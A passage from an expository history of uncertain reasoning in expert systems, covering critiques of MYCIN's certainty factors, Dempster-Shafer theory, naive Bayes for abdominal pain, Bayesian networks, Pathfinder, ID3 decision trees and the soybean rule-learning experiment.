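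These two hypotheses cannot be rival identities for the same organism, because their final probabilities add up to more than 1. But certainty factors can also rank rivals in the wrong order. If one organism's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, their certainty factors are 0.1 and 0.33. A doctor looking for the most probable organism would then wrongly pick the second. Adams noted that the problem disappears if all the hypotheses have the same prior probability, which is roughly what MYCIN assumed about organisms. The problem also affected MYCIN less than it would have affected most programs, because MYCIN chose treatment for a group of leading candidates and not just the first.

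Adams also found that much of the method can be derived from ordinary probability theory. The formula for combining supporting rules follows from Bayes' rule if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among all patients and among those without the disease. He showed that assuming independence among patients with the disease limits the numbers experts can choose.

Suppose that one patient in 11 has a disease, and that a test result has an MB of 0.7. The result raises the probability of disease from 1/11 to 8/11, a factor of eight. If a second result is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, the two factors multiply. The second factor can be at most 1.375, which would raise the probability from 8/11 to 1 and corresponds to an MB of less than 0.04. An expert who also gave the second result an MB of 0.7 would therefore be inconsistent, but MYCIN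 would have accepted both values and combined them into 0.91.

### Heckerman's proof

David Heckerman, also at Stanford, then proved in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) that the original definition of certainty factors contradicts the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. Under that definition, the order of the evidence affects the result, although the designers had required that it should not.

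Heckerman demonstrated this with a hypothesis that has a prior probability of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a certainty factor of 0.7, and another with −0.5:

1. With the favorable evidence first, the probability rises by 0.7 of the remaining 0.6, to 0.82. The unfavorable evidence then halves it, to 0.41.
2. With the unfavorable evidence first, the probability falls to 0.2. The favorable evidence then raises it by 0.7 of the remaining 0.8, to 0.76.

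MYCIN's formula gives a combined certainty factor of 0.4 in both cases, so it cannot be working with the quantity that the designers defined.

A real consultation shows the same mismatch. Under the definition, a hypothesis's certainty factor is never higher than its probability, so the certainty factors of rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, as Shortliffe noted. Yet MYCIN ended the consultation with certainty factors of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.70 for *Bacteroides* as the identity of a single organism.

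Heckerman's remedy was to keep the formulas and change the definition. He based the new one on the likelihood ratio, written λ, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

λ = P(e|h) / P(e|not h)

The guard hears a noise with a probability of 0.8 if the player is in the next room and 0.1 if he is not, so the likelihood ratio λ is 8. The odds that the player is there start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by λ gives odds of 2 to 1, which equal the probability of 0.67 found before.

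The new certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 if it is less. The noise now has a certainty factor of 0.875 instead of 0.58. With this definition, MYCIN's revised formula, which van Melle introduced to stop one rule from overwhelming eight, is exactly equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. The eight supporting rules, at 0.999, have a combined ratio of 1,000, and the contrary rule, at −0.8, has a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.995, the same as van Melle's 0.199/0.2.

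### The price of the repair

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once the doctor knows whether the hypothesis is true or false, one piece does not change the probability of another. This is a weaker assumption than the one Adams examined, since the evidence no longer has to be independent among patients as a whole. But it is still hard to meet when there are more than two possibilities, and MYCIN had 120 organisms to choose from. Suppose the organism is not *E. coli*, and that two findings are both common with one of the remaining bacteria and rare with the others. The first finding makes that organism more likely, which makes the second finding more likely, so the two are not independent given "not *E. coli*".

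The rules must also form a tree, with only one path from any piece of evidence to a conclusion, but MYCIN's rules did not. Heckerman concluded that practical programs rarely meet these conditions.

Heckerman's later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives an example of how the formula for combining certainty factors can go wrong. After the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the radio, television and newspapers might all report thousands of deaths. If each report is given a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula combines the three into 0.875, even if they all rely on the same telephone interview. In that case there is really only one piece of evidence, and the total should stay close to 0.5.

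Rules also work poorly when one effect has several possible causes. A car that won't start may have a dead battery or an empty tank. If the radio is dead too, the battery becomes the likelier cause, and an empty tank becomes less likely than before. But the rule "if the car will not start, the tank is empty" has the same strength whether or not the radio works. The mechanic could add a rule that a dead radio is evidence against an empty tank, but it would also apply when the car starts normally, when the radio is no evidence about the fuel. Getting every case right would take a separate rule for each combination of observations, and rules were supposed to make listing every combination unnecessary.

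Heckerman traced these errors to the independence of the rules. In logic, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, regardless of how someone learned A or what else they know. But a rule that holds only 80% of the time has unstated exceptions, and other evidence may affect whether one of them applies. The independence that made rules easy to add therefore also meant that their degrees of certainty could not always be combined correctly.

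MYCIN also lost information when a condition was probably false. If people who like parties tend to volunteer, then learning that someone dislikes parties makes it less likely that he volunteers. MYCIN would draw no conclusion, because it ignored rules whose conditions had failed. Its designers had dropped "else" clauses as unnecessary, but Heckerman showed that an uncertain rule needs a second number for the case where its condition is false.

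Finally, MYCIN's rules ran from symptoms to diseases, so experts had to estimate how strongly a symptom pointed to a disease. Heckerman cites psychological research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to argue that people are more comfortable judging how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable, whereas how strongly the symptom points to the disease also depends on how common the disease is and what else could cause the symptom.

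### The designers' reply

The designers knew about most of these problems early on. In January 1976, before Adams's article appeared, Shortliffe raised several of them in an internal memo and outlined five alternatives. He favored looking closely at one that added prior probabilities. The group never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already giving excellent advice. Some members also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule, even though a method using two or more would have been sounder.

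The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had pressed them to state whether they were modeling how doctors think or how doctors ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that reached decisions as good as an expert's and that doctors could follow.

MYCIN met the first of these aims in the blinded evaluation. Adams accepted the program's success and attributed it to short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses. But in the rounding test, MYCIN usually chose the same drugs after its certainty factors were rounded to 0, 0.5 and 1, so its good choices are little evidence that it handled the numbers correctly. Heckerman suggested that the details of uncertainty may not have been critical to its performance. The designers' reply is therefore a good defense of MYCIN but a weak argument for using the same method elsewhere.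 They nearly conceded this when they agreed that the flaws might matter a great deal in some other fields.

### Fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory

Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed, was one of two alternatives to certainty factors that attracted attention at the time. It deals more with vague words than with uncertain facts. Doctors using MYCIN sometimes had to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and could answer "yes" with a certainty of 0.7. With fuzzy logic, the program would compare the doctor's idea of an adequate dose with the rule writer's. MYCIN's designers thought this was more detail than their information justified, although they used the lowest number for conditions joined by "and" and the highest for those joined by "or", which is also standard in fuzzy logic.

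Dempster-Shafer theory lets evidence support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among its members. A negative gram stain, for instance, can support "one of the gram-negative organisms" and leave open which. The theory also keeps support for and against a hypothesis separate when evidence conflicts. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, take one rule that supports *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and another that opposes it with 0.8. MYCIN would combine these into a single number, −0.67. The theory assigns about 0.12 to *Pseudomonas* and 0.71 to its being something else, and leaves 0.18 uncommitted. MYCIN's formula for combining supporting rules is a special case of the theory's formula. The drawback is the amount of computation, since 120 organisms form about 10³⁶ possible groups. Gordon and Shortliffe had a fast method for rules about single organisms,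 but it would not cover rules about whole families of bacteria, which were the theory's main attraction. They had not put the theory into MYCIN when they wrote.

Later work on Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, compared the methods directly. According to *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, naive Bayes did considerably better than both certainty factors and Dempster-Shafer theory, even though it assumes that findings are independent for each disease, a simplification that certainty factors were meant to avoid. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, eventually came to favor probability. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommended belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, as a way to overcome many of the limits of certainty factors.

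## From weighted rules to probability

Medical programs already used probability when MYCIN's designers rejected it. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted had proposed a simple way to use it for diagnosis in 1959, and some of the programs that followed did very well. Researchers returned to probability in the 1980s, partly because those programs had been better than their reputation and partly because there was now a practical way to record which facts depend on which.

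### Bayes' theorem and abdominal pain

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, which equals P(e|h) × P(h) + P(e|not h) × P(not h).

Suppose that 28% of patients who reach a hospital with sudden abdominal pain have appendicitis. Suppose also that the pain is at the lower right in 70% of those with appendicitis and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, 280 have appendicitis, and 196 of them have pain at the lower right. Another 144 patients have pain there but don't have appendicitis. The probability of appendicitis, given pain at the lower right, is therefore 196/340, or about 0.58.

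Real patients have many findings, and the theorem then needs the probability of the whole combination for each disease. Ledley and Lusted's method, now known as simple or naive Bayes, avoids this with two assumptions. The patient has exactly one of the diseases on a list, and the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. For each disease d, the program multiplies

P(d) × P(f₁|d) × P(f₂|d) × … × P(fₙ|d)

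where each f is one of the patient's findings. It then divides each product by the total for all the diseases, so that the results add up to 1.

F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues tested a program of this kind on 304 emergency patients with acute abdominal pain at the General Infirmary in Leeds over 11 months in 1971. They entered the findings that a registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, had recorded on first seeing each patient. The treating doctors did not see the program's diagnoses. In most cases an operation later showed what was wrong.

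| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons (junior doctors), who saw 266 of the patients | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see each patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The program diagnosed 279 patients correctly, and the senior doctors 242. De Dombal's group counted ten cases as errors by the program even though it couldn't have got them right. Eight patients had conditions that weren't on its list of seven diagnoses, and in two cases the doctors couldn't agree on the findings. The senior doctors also often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

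The doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain turned out to have no apparent cause, while the program did so in only six. Some of these mistakes might be excused as caution, since it is safer to remove a healthy appendix than to leave one that is about to burst. But the doctors also recognized only 75 of the 85 patients who did have appendicitis, while the program recognized 84.

This is strong evidence that simple Bayes can work, and the test was much larger than MYCIN's. But the problem suited the method unusually well, because seven diagnoses covered 97% of the patients. In a later trial, doctors had the program's help, and their initial accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Some of that improvement may have come from the standard form doctors had to use to record their findings.

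### Why full probability looked unmanageable

The weak point of simple Bayes is the independence assumption. Suppose every patient with pain at the lower right is also tender there, and nobody else is. The tenderness then adds no information, so the probability of appendicitis should stay at 0.58. Simple Bayes multiplies by the same numbers a second time and gives 0.83.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, describe how researchers turned against the method in the early 1970s. Critics said that the successful programs covered unrealistically small fields and that the errors would become unacceptable in larger ones. One group later showed that a program became less accurate as it used more features, and traced the decline to violations of the independence assumption.

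Dropping the assumption seemed even worse. MYCIN's designers had faced more than a million combinations of 20 findings for each organism. Charniak (1983) pointed out in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* that with fifty or sixty findings, the patient's combination has probably never occurred before, so nobody can have statistics on it. If a patient can have several diseases at once, 60 diseases also give about 10¹⁸ possible combinations. Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, adds that researchers in artificial intelligence preferred other methods because those methods were simple, fast and easy to explain, and needed little data.

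Eugene Charniak set out to explain the limitations of Bayesian statistics but found, to his "initial horror", that the limitations seemed less important the more he examined them. He argued that strong dependence among symptoms would defeat any method. If the meaning of each symptom changes with every combination of the others, no program can add up evidence piece by piece, whatever kind of number it uses.

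Doctors can also explain much of the dependence. Arterial sclerosis can lead to a heart condition in which blood backs up into the lungs. A patient with sclerosis and one lung symptom probably has this condition, and so is likely to have other lung symptoms. The symptoms are therefore not independent given sclerosis, but they may well be independent given the heart condition. Adding the heart condition to the program as an intermediate step removes the problem but requires one more number.

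This doesn't always work. Two heart murmurs, for example, can depend on each other with no natural intermediate condition to explain why. Charniak suggested handling such cases as MYCIN did, with a rule that mentions both findings. He also conceded that patients with several diseases still required heuristics. He didn't expect Bayesian programs to make better diagnoses, because he thought MYCIN and its rivals were already largely Bayesian in practice, whatever their designers said.

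### PROSPECTOR's two numbers

PROSPECTOR, a 1970s program that advised geologists on where to find ore, kept if-then rules but based their strengths on probability. Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson published the method in 1976. Each rule had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent.

The guard listening for a noise shows why a rule needs two weights, one for when the evidence is present and one for when it is absent. A noise multiplies the odds that the player is in the next room by 8. Silence, which MYCIN would have ignored, has a probability of 0.2 if the player is there and 0.9 if he is not, so it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

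The idea of giving a piece of evidence a fixed weight is much older than expert systems. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 proposed using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so people can combine pieces of evidence by adding their weights. But a piece's weight stays the same regardless of the other evidence only if the pieces are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. PROSPECTOR's rules had a sounder basis than MYCIN's, but they still depended on this condition.

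### Why an uncertain rule cannot stand alone

David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, both then at Stanford, argued that almost no practical set of uncertain rules meets the condition. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986), they distinguished two senses in which people had called rules modular. *Syntactic* modularity means that a programmer can add or remove a rule without rewriting the others. *Semantic* modularity means that doing so doesn't affect whether the others are correct.

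Unlike logical rules, which are modular in both syntax and meaning, uncertain rules are modular only in syntax. A programmer can add an uncertain rule without changing the others, but the right strength for it depends on what else is known.

Heckerman and Horvitz illustrated this with three urns. One contains only white balls, one only black balls, and one an equal mix. Someone receives an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again. If the first ball is black, the probability that the urn is the mixed one stays at one-third. A black ball rules out the white urn, but it is twice as likely to come from the black urn as from the mixed one, and the two effects cancel.

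If the first ball is white and the second is black, the urn must be the mixed one. So the rule "if the ball is black, the urn is mixed" should have a strength of 0 when nothing else is known and 1 after a white ball, which means no fixed strength is right. This happens even though the draws are independent for any given urn, and it can happen whenever there are more than two possibilities.

Chaining rules causes a different problem. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani give the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis", with a certainty factor of 0.7. Peritonitis is inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, and a burst appendix is one cause. A ruptured ectopic pregnancy would also cause it, so if a patient has vaginal bleeding, which suggests such a rupture, peritonitis becomes more likely. The rule then makes appendicitis more likely too, but it should become less likely, because the pregnancy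 would explain the inflammation.

### The burglar alarm

The best-known example comes from a 1983 paper by Jin Kim and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. A neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Before rushing home, Holmes remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive, he hears a radio report of an earthquake.

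Russell and Norvig's textbook gives a version of this story with numbers that have become standard. On any day, the probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002, and the two events are independent. The table shows what to expect in a million days.

| What happens | Days | Probability that the alarm sounds | Days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |
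| Burglary only | 998 | 0.94 | 938 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 0.29 | 579 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 0.001 | 997 |

The alarm sounds on 2,516 days, and there is a burglary on 940 of them. Once Holmes knows the alarm has sounded, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.001 to 940/2,516, or about 0.37. When he learns of the earthquake, only the 581 days with both an alarm and an earthquake still matter. There is a burglary on two of those days, so the probability drops to about 0.003.

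Researchers call this *explaining away*. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so Holmes has little reason left to suspect a burglar. The probability of a burglary stays slightly above 0.001 because a burglary would still have made the alarm more likely to sound.

A rule "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary" with a fixed weight cannot produce both results. Without news of an earthquake, an alarm is about 596 times as likely on a day with a burglary as on a day without one, so the rule should multiply the odds of a burglary by about 596. On a day with an earthquake, the probability of an alarm is 0.95 with a burglary and 0.29 without one, so the rule should multiply the odds by only 3.3. These multipliers correspond to 0.998 and 0.69 in Heckerman's revised certainty factors.

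Adding a rule that an earthquake is evidence against a burglary would not help either. When Holmes has no information about the alarm, an earthquake should leave the probability of a burglary at 0.001, but the new rule would lower it. The earthquake should affect that probability only when Holmes has information about the alarm, and a rule that links two facts cannot express this dependence on a third. The mechanic had the same problem with the dead radio and the empty fuel tank.

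### Bayesian networks

Pearl's solution, which he named the Bayesian network in 1985, was to draw the dependencies first and then attach the numbers to the drawing. *A probabilistic reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (1990) gives the usual definition, under the name "belief network". Each node in the diagram represents an uncertain quantity. Arrows join some of the nodes, often from a cause to its direct effect, and no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. Each node has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows leading into it.

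In the textbook's network, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and from "alarm" to two neighbors, John and Mary, who may each phone. The missing arrows matter too. There is no arrow from "burglary" to "John phones", so a burglary can affect John's call only through the alarm. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, the burglary makes no further difference to whether John phones. Heckerman and Horvitz note that this would be wrong if Holmes suspected his neighbor of being the burglar, in which case he could add an arrow.

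The network gives the probability of any complete state of affairs as a product, with one factor for each node:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For example, the probability that both neighbors phone about an alarm on a day with no burglary and no earthquake is

0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0006

The last two factors are the textbook's probabilities that John and Mary phone when the alarm sounds. Any other probability can be calculated by adding up such products. If both neighbors phone, the probability of a burglary is about 0.28. This is lower than the 0.37 when the alarm is known to have sounded, because the neighbors sometimes phone when it hasn't.

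Five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations, so a full table of their probabilities needs 31 numbers, since all 32 add up to 1 and the last can be worked out from the rest. The network needs ten: one each for the burglary and the earthquake, four for the alarm, and two for each neighbor. For twenty such facts, a full table needs 1,048,575 numbers, while a network where no node has more than three parents needs at most 160.

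So system builders did not have to choose between simple Bayes and full probability. Simple Bayes is a small network with an arrow from the disease to each finding and no other arrows. Someone who knows that two findings depend on each other can add an arrow between them and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The heart condition in Charniak's example would be a node between the sclerosis and the lung symptoms.

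Networks also keep some of the convenience of rules. In Heckerman and Horvitz's continuation of the story, Holmes realizes that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on his neighbor the year before. He adds a node for April Fools' Day, with an arrow to the phone call. Only the table for the phone call has to change, because no other node has a new arrow leading into it. Heckerman and Horvitz call this a weaker form of modularity. In a rule-based system, nobody has to revise anything when a rule is added, but the old rules' strengths may then be wrong.

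A node with many parents still needs a large table. If ten things could set off the alarm, its table would have 1,024 numbers. Kim and Pearl reduced this to about ten by assuming that each cause fails to produce the effect independently of the others. A burglary alone fails to set off the alarm with probability 0.06, and an earthquake alone with probability 0.71, so both fail together with probability 0.06 × 0.71, or about 0.04. The probability of an alarm when both occur is therefore about 0.96, close to the textbook's 0.95.

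### Pathfinder

The Pathfinder project, which Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, tried nearly all of these methods on one problem. Its program helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. These diseases are difficult to diagnose, and in a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases, specialists had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features.

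The original version used logical rules, with no degrees of certainty. It went through them in a fixed order, so it often asked about features that couldn't help distinguish between the diseases still under consideration. These questions frustrated Bharat Nathwani, the project's main expert. Certainty factors might have dealt with the uncertainty, but they wouldn't have fixed the questions, and the group abandoned rules.

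They considered fuzzy logic next, but quickly decided that the vague words themselves were the problem. One expert called a certain type of cell "rare" if a section of four square centimeters contained one to five of them, while another allowed up to ten. Instead of using fuzzy logic, the group got four experts to agree on exact definitions.

The second version used a simplified form of Dempster-Shafer theory, and Nathwani was satisfied with it. Then the group noticed that they could read the numbers he had given them as probabilities, and they switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him. Heckerman (1988) recalls in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* that after running several cases, Nathwani exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

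Heckerman's formal comparison of simple Bayes with the simplified Dempster-Shafer method and a version of the certainty-factor formula confirmed this impression. All three methods started from the same probabilities and differed only in how they combined them. Heckerman compared their results with the probabilities the expert gave for the same cases. One of his measures accounted for how serious each mistake would be. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease means some weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can reduce the chance of a cure from 90% to less than 20%.

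The comparison judged each method against the same expert who had supplied the probabilities, so it shows that simple Bayes best reproduced his reasoning, not necessarily that it found the right disease most often. The certainty-factor formula may also have been at a disadvantage, because Heckerman calculated its likelihood ratios from the expert's probabilities instead of asking for them directly. The expert had found such ratios much harder to judge. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields, but they refute a claim he had heard at several workshops, that the choice of method makes no real difference in a large system.

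The result surprised the group, who had avoided simple Bayes because it assumes that findings are independent given each disease. They later worked out that the other methods, which researchers had adopted to escape this unrealistic assumption, made it too. Less obviously, those methods also assumed that findings are independent given the *absence* of each disease, which is almost never true when there are more than two diseases, as with the three urns.

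Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani also cite a more general argument for probability, known as the Dutch book. Anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. MYCIN once gave 0.74 to *E. coli* and 0.70 to *Bacteroides* as the identity of a single organism. Someone who used these numbers as betting prices would pay 74 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the organism was *E. coli*, and 70 cents for a similar ticket on *Bacteroides*. At most one ticket could win, so they would lose at least 44 cents. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because MYCIN's designers never meant certainty factors as prices, and beliefs that obey the rules of probability can still be badly wrong.

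The group then built a Bayesian network for the lymph nodes to include dependencies that simple Bayes had left out. For example, in certain diseases an abundance of follicles (round structures) makes damage to the spaces between them much more likely. The existing techniques for drawing such a network were inadequate for a field this large. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes the new techniques Heckerman developed, which let the expert concentrate on telling similar diseases apart. In a formal evaluation, the new version was at least as accurate as the expert.

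Pathfinder also had a better way to choose its questions. For each feature the pathologist had not yet examined, it calculated how much the answer would improve the final decision on average, and subtracted the cost of looking. It recommended the feature with the highest net value. This required numbers for how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be. The group got them from Nathwani, partly by asking what he would pay to avoid small risks of death. He would pay about $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. The program looked only one question ahead, because considering every possible series of questions would have taken far too long.

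A commercial version called Intellipath went on sale in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992, whereas MYCIN had never been used on hospital wards.

### What a network costs

Even a small set of tables can take a long time to use. To find the probability of one disease, a program may have to add up the products for every combination of the facts it doesn't know, and a hundred unknown yes-or-no facts have about 10³⁰ combinations. Faster methods exist for networks like the burglar alarm, where only one path joins any two nodes. But Greg Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN's certainty factors, proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks in general is NP-hard. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (Suermondt, Cooper and Heckerman, 1990) concludes that a method fast enough for every network is unlikely ever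 to be found.

This applies to the worst case, and Pathfinder's network was easier to handle. The standard method at the time gathered the nodes into small groups and passed probabilities between them. It was fast enough on Pathfinder, but Suermondt and colleagues found a way to speed it up. The disease node had arrows to all but two of the features, so it connected nearly the whole network. When the program assumed a particular disease, the network split into separate pieces, and only the pieces with new findings needed any work. The program did this for each of the 63 diseases in turn, then combined the results.

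On 20 test cases, the new method took 53% as long as the old one on average. Nine cases took about 11% as long, while the other 11 took about 87% because they involved a large piece with 29 features that could not be split into smaller ones. Running time depends much more on how the facts are connected than on how many there are.

People also have to build the network. Pathfinder's latest version had more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million, and most came from the expert's judgement because measuring them would have taken too much time and money. William Clancey had doubted that anyone could tell a certainty factor of 0.05 from one of 0.1, and the same doubt applies to these probabilities. A network therefore does not remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because the expert has to supply more numbers than a set of rules would need, as well as the arrows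 between variables.

A probability has a definite meaning outside the program, unlike a certainty factor as MYCIN's experts used the term. Anyone with enough hospital records can count how often patients with a disease have a particular symptom, but nobody could use those records to check whether 0.7 was the right certainty factor for a rule. Records can also show which symptoms matter. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher (1991) returned to acute abdominal pain and used statistical tests on past cases to pick out the symptoms most relevant to each disease.

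## Learning rules from examples

Records of past cases can supply if-then rules as well as probabilities. A program can be both rule-based and learned, although people often treat the two as opposites, because "rule-based" describes the form of its knowledge and "learned" describes where that knowledge came from. A person could write the rule "if the morning is overcast, go out", or an algorithm could find it in a table of past mornings, and the rule would run the same way.

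### ID3 and the weather table

Interviewing experts produced rules too slowly for expert systems. Quinlan (1986) wrote in *Induction of Decision Trees* that it usually yielded a few rules per person per day. At five a day, one interviewer would have needed about five years to produce XCON's 6,200 rules.

Ross Quinlan's program ID3 builds a decision tree from cases whose answers are already known. It began with a chess problem that Donald Michie set as an exercise for a graduate class at Stanford in 1978, according to his *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). The task was to tell whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a certain number of moves. Michie thought this too complex to program by ordinary means. Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried the exercise and solved it by extending a method of the psychologist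 Earl Hunt, whom he had assisted as a student.

ID3 starts with all the cases in one group. If they all have the same answer, the tree is just that answer. Otherwise the program picks an attribute, divides the cases by its values, and repeats the process on each smaller group. Picking the attribute is the hard part, because a poor choice leads to a large tree that may work only on the cases it was built from.

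Quinlan's example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, which gives the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for each. Nine mornings were suitable for some unspecified activity and five were not. ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Here p is the proportion of suitable mornings and q the proportion of unsuitable ones. Entropy is 0 if all the mornings have the same answer and 1 if half are suitable and half are not. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For the whole table, p is 9/14 and q is 5/14, so the entropy is 0.940 bits.

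Dividing the mornings by outlook gives three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average entropy of the groups, weighted by their size, is

5/14 × 0.971 + 4/14 × 0 + 5/14 × 0.971 = 0.694

The *information gain* of an attribute is the amount by which it reduces the entropy. For outlook, this is 0.940 − 0.694, or 0.246 bits. The gain is 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 tests outlook first.

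The overcast mornings need no further test. Among the sunny ones, humidity separates the suitable from the unsuitable perfectly, and among the rainy ones wind does. The finished tree never tests temperature. It is equivalent to this ladder:

1. If it is sunny and the humidity is high, no.
2. Else, if it is raining and windy, no.
3. Else, yes.

The four attributes allow 36 kinds of morning, and the table contains only 14 of them. The tree also gives answers for the other 22, which is the purpose of learning it, but the table does not guarantee that those answers are right.

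Quinlan tested ID3 on cases it had not seen. In one version of the chess problem, 49 yes-or-no attributes reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 distinct descriptions. Trees built from a random fifth of these descriptions classified more than 84% of the rest correctly. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 65% of the time.

### Misleading and missing facts

Information gain can be high for an attribute that is useless for prediction. If the weather table included the date, each date would form a group of one morning with an entropy of 0. The date would have the highest possible gain, 0.940, and ID3 would choose it, although it would not help classify next Saturday morning. One of ID3's successors, ASSISTANT, avoided this by allowing only tests with two outcomes.

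Errors in the records cause a similar problem. If someone mistakenly marked one overcast morning as unsuitable, the smallest tree that fitted the table would grow from 8 nodes to 12. Quinlan's remedy was a statistical test that let the program use an attribute only if its apparent connection with the answer was very unlikely to be chance. When no attribute passed, the program stopped dividing the group and gave the most common answer in it.

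Quinlan also found a better way than a ladder's to handle "not known". When a fact that the tree tests is missing, the program follows every branch and weights each by its share of the original cases. Suppose a morning is humid and windy, but the outlook wasn't recorded. The sunny and rainy branches both lead to "no", with weights of 5/14 each, and the overcast branch leads to "yes", with a weight of 4/14. The total for "no" is 10/14, so the program answers "no". In a test with 39 attributes, Quinlan deleted a tenth of all the values, both from the cases used to build the tree and from those used to test it, and the tree still classified nearly 90% correctly.

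### The soybean experiment

In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois published the best-known comparison of learned rules with rules from experts, using soybean diseases as the subject. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, gave results for 340 cases in 1983. Their program, PLANT/ds, could run with either of two sets of rules. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A learning program produced the other set from several hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed.

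A plant could match a rule partially. In the pathologists' rules, important signs counted for 80% of the score and confirming signs for 20%. For example, a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August had all three important signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs, so powdery mildew scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew, which grows on the lower surface, still scored 0.79 because the plant met most of its other conditions. PLANT/ds listed every disease that scored within 0.2 of the best, so it would list both.

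| Result on 340 cases | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The learned rules ranked the right disease first in about 332 cases, against 244 for the pathologists' rules. But the pathologists' rules nearly always listed the right disease as a possibility, so their main weakness was in distinguishing it from similar diseases.

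The number of cases used for learning is less certain. The *Large Soybean Database* (1988), a public version of the data, contains 307 cases of 19 diseases. Earlier work used only 15 of these diseases, which account for 290 cases. A later study trained its program on 290 cases and tested it on 340, so the 1980 experiment probably used the same split.

Michie describes an earlier version, from 1976, with 307 cases for learning and 376 for testing. The learned rules got one of the 376 wrong, while the rules of the pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time. Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%. He then gave them up and adopted the machine's rules for his own reference.

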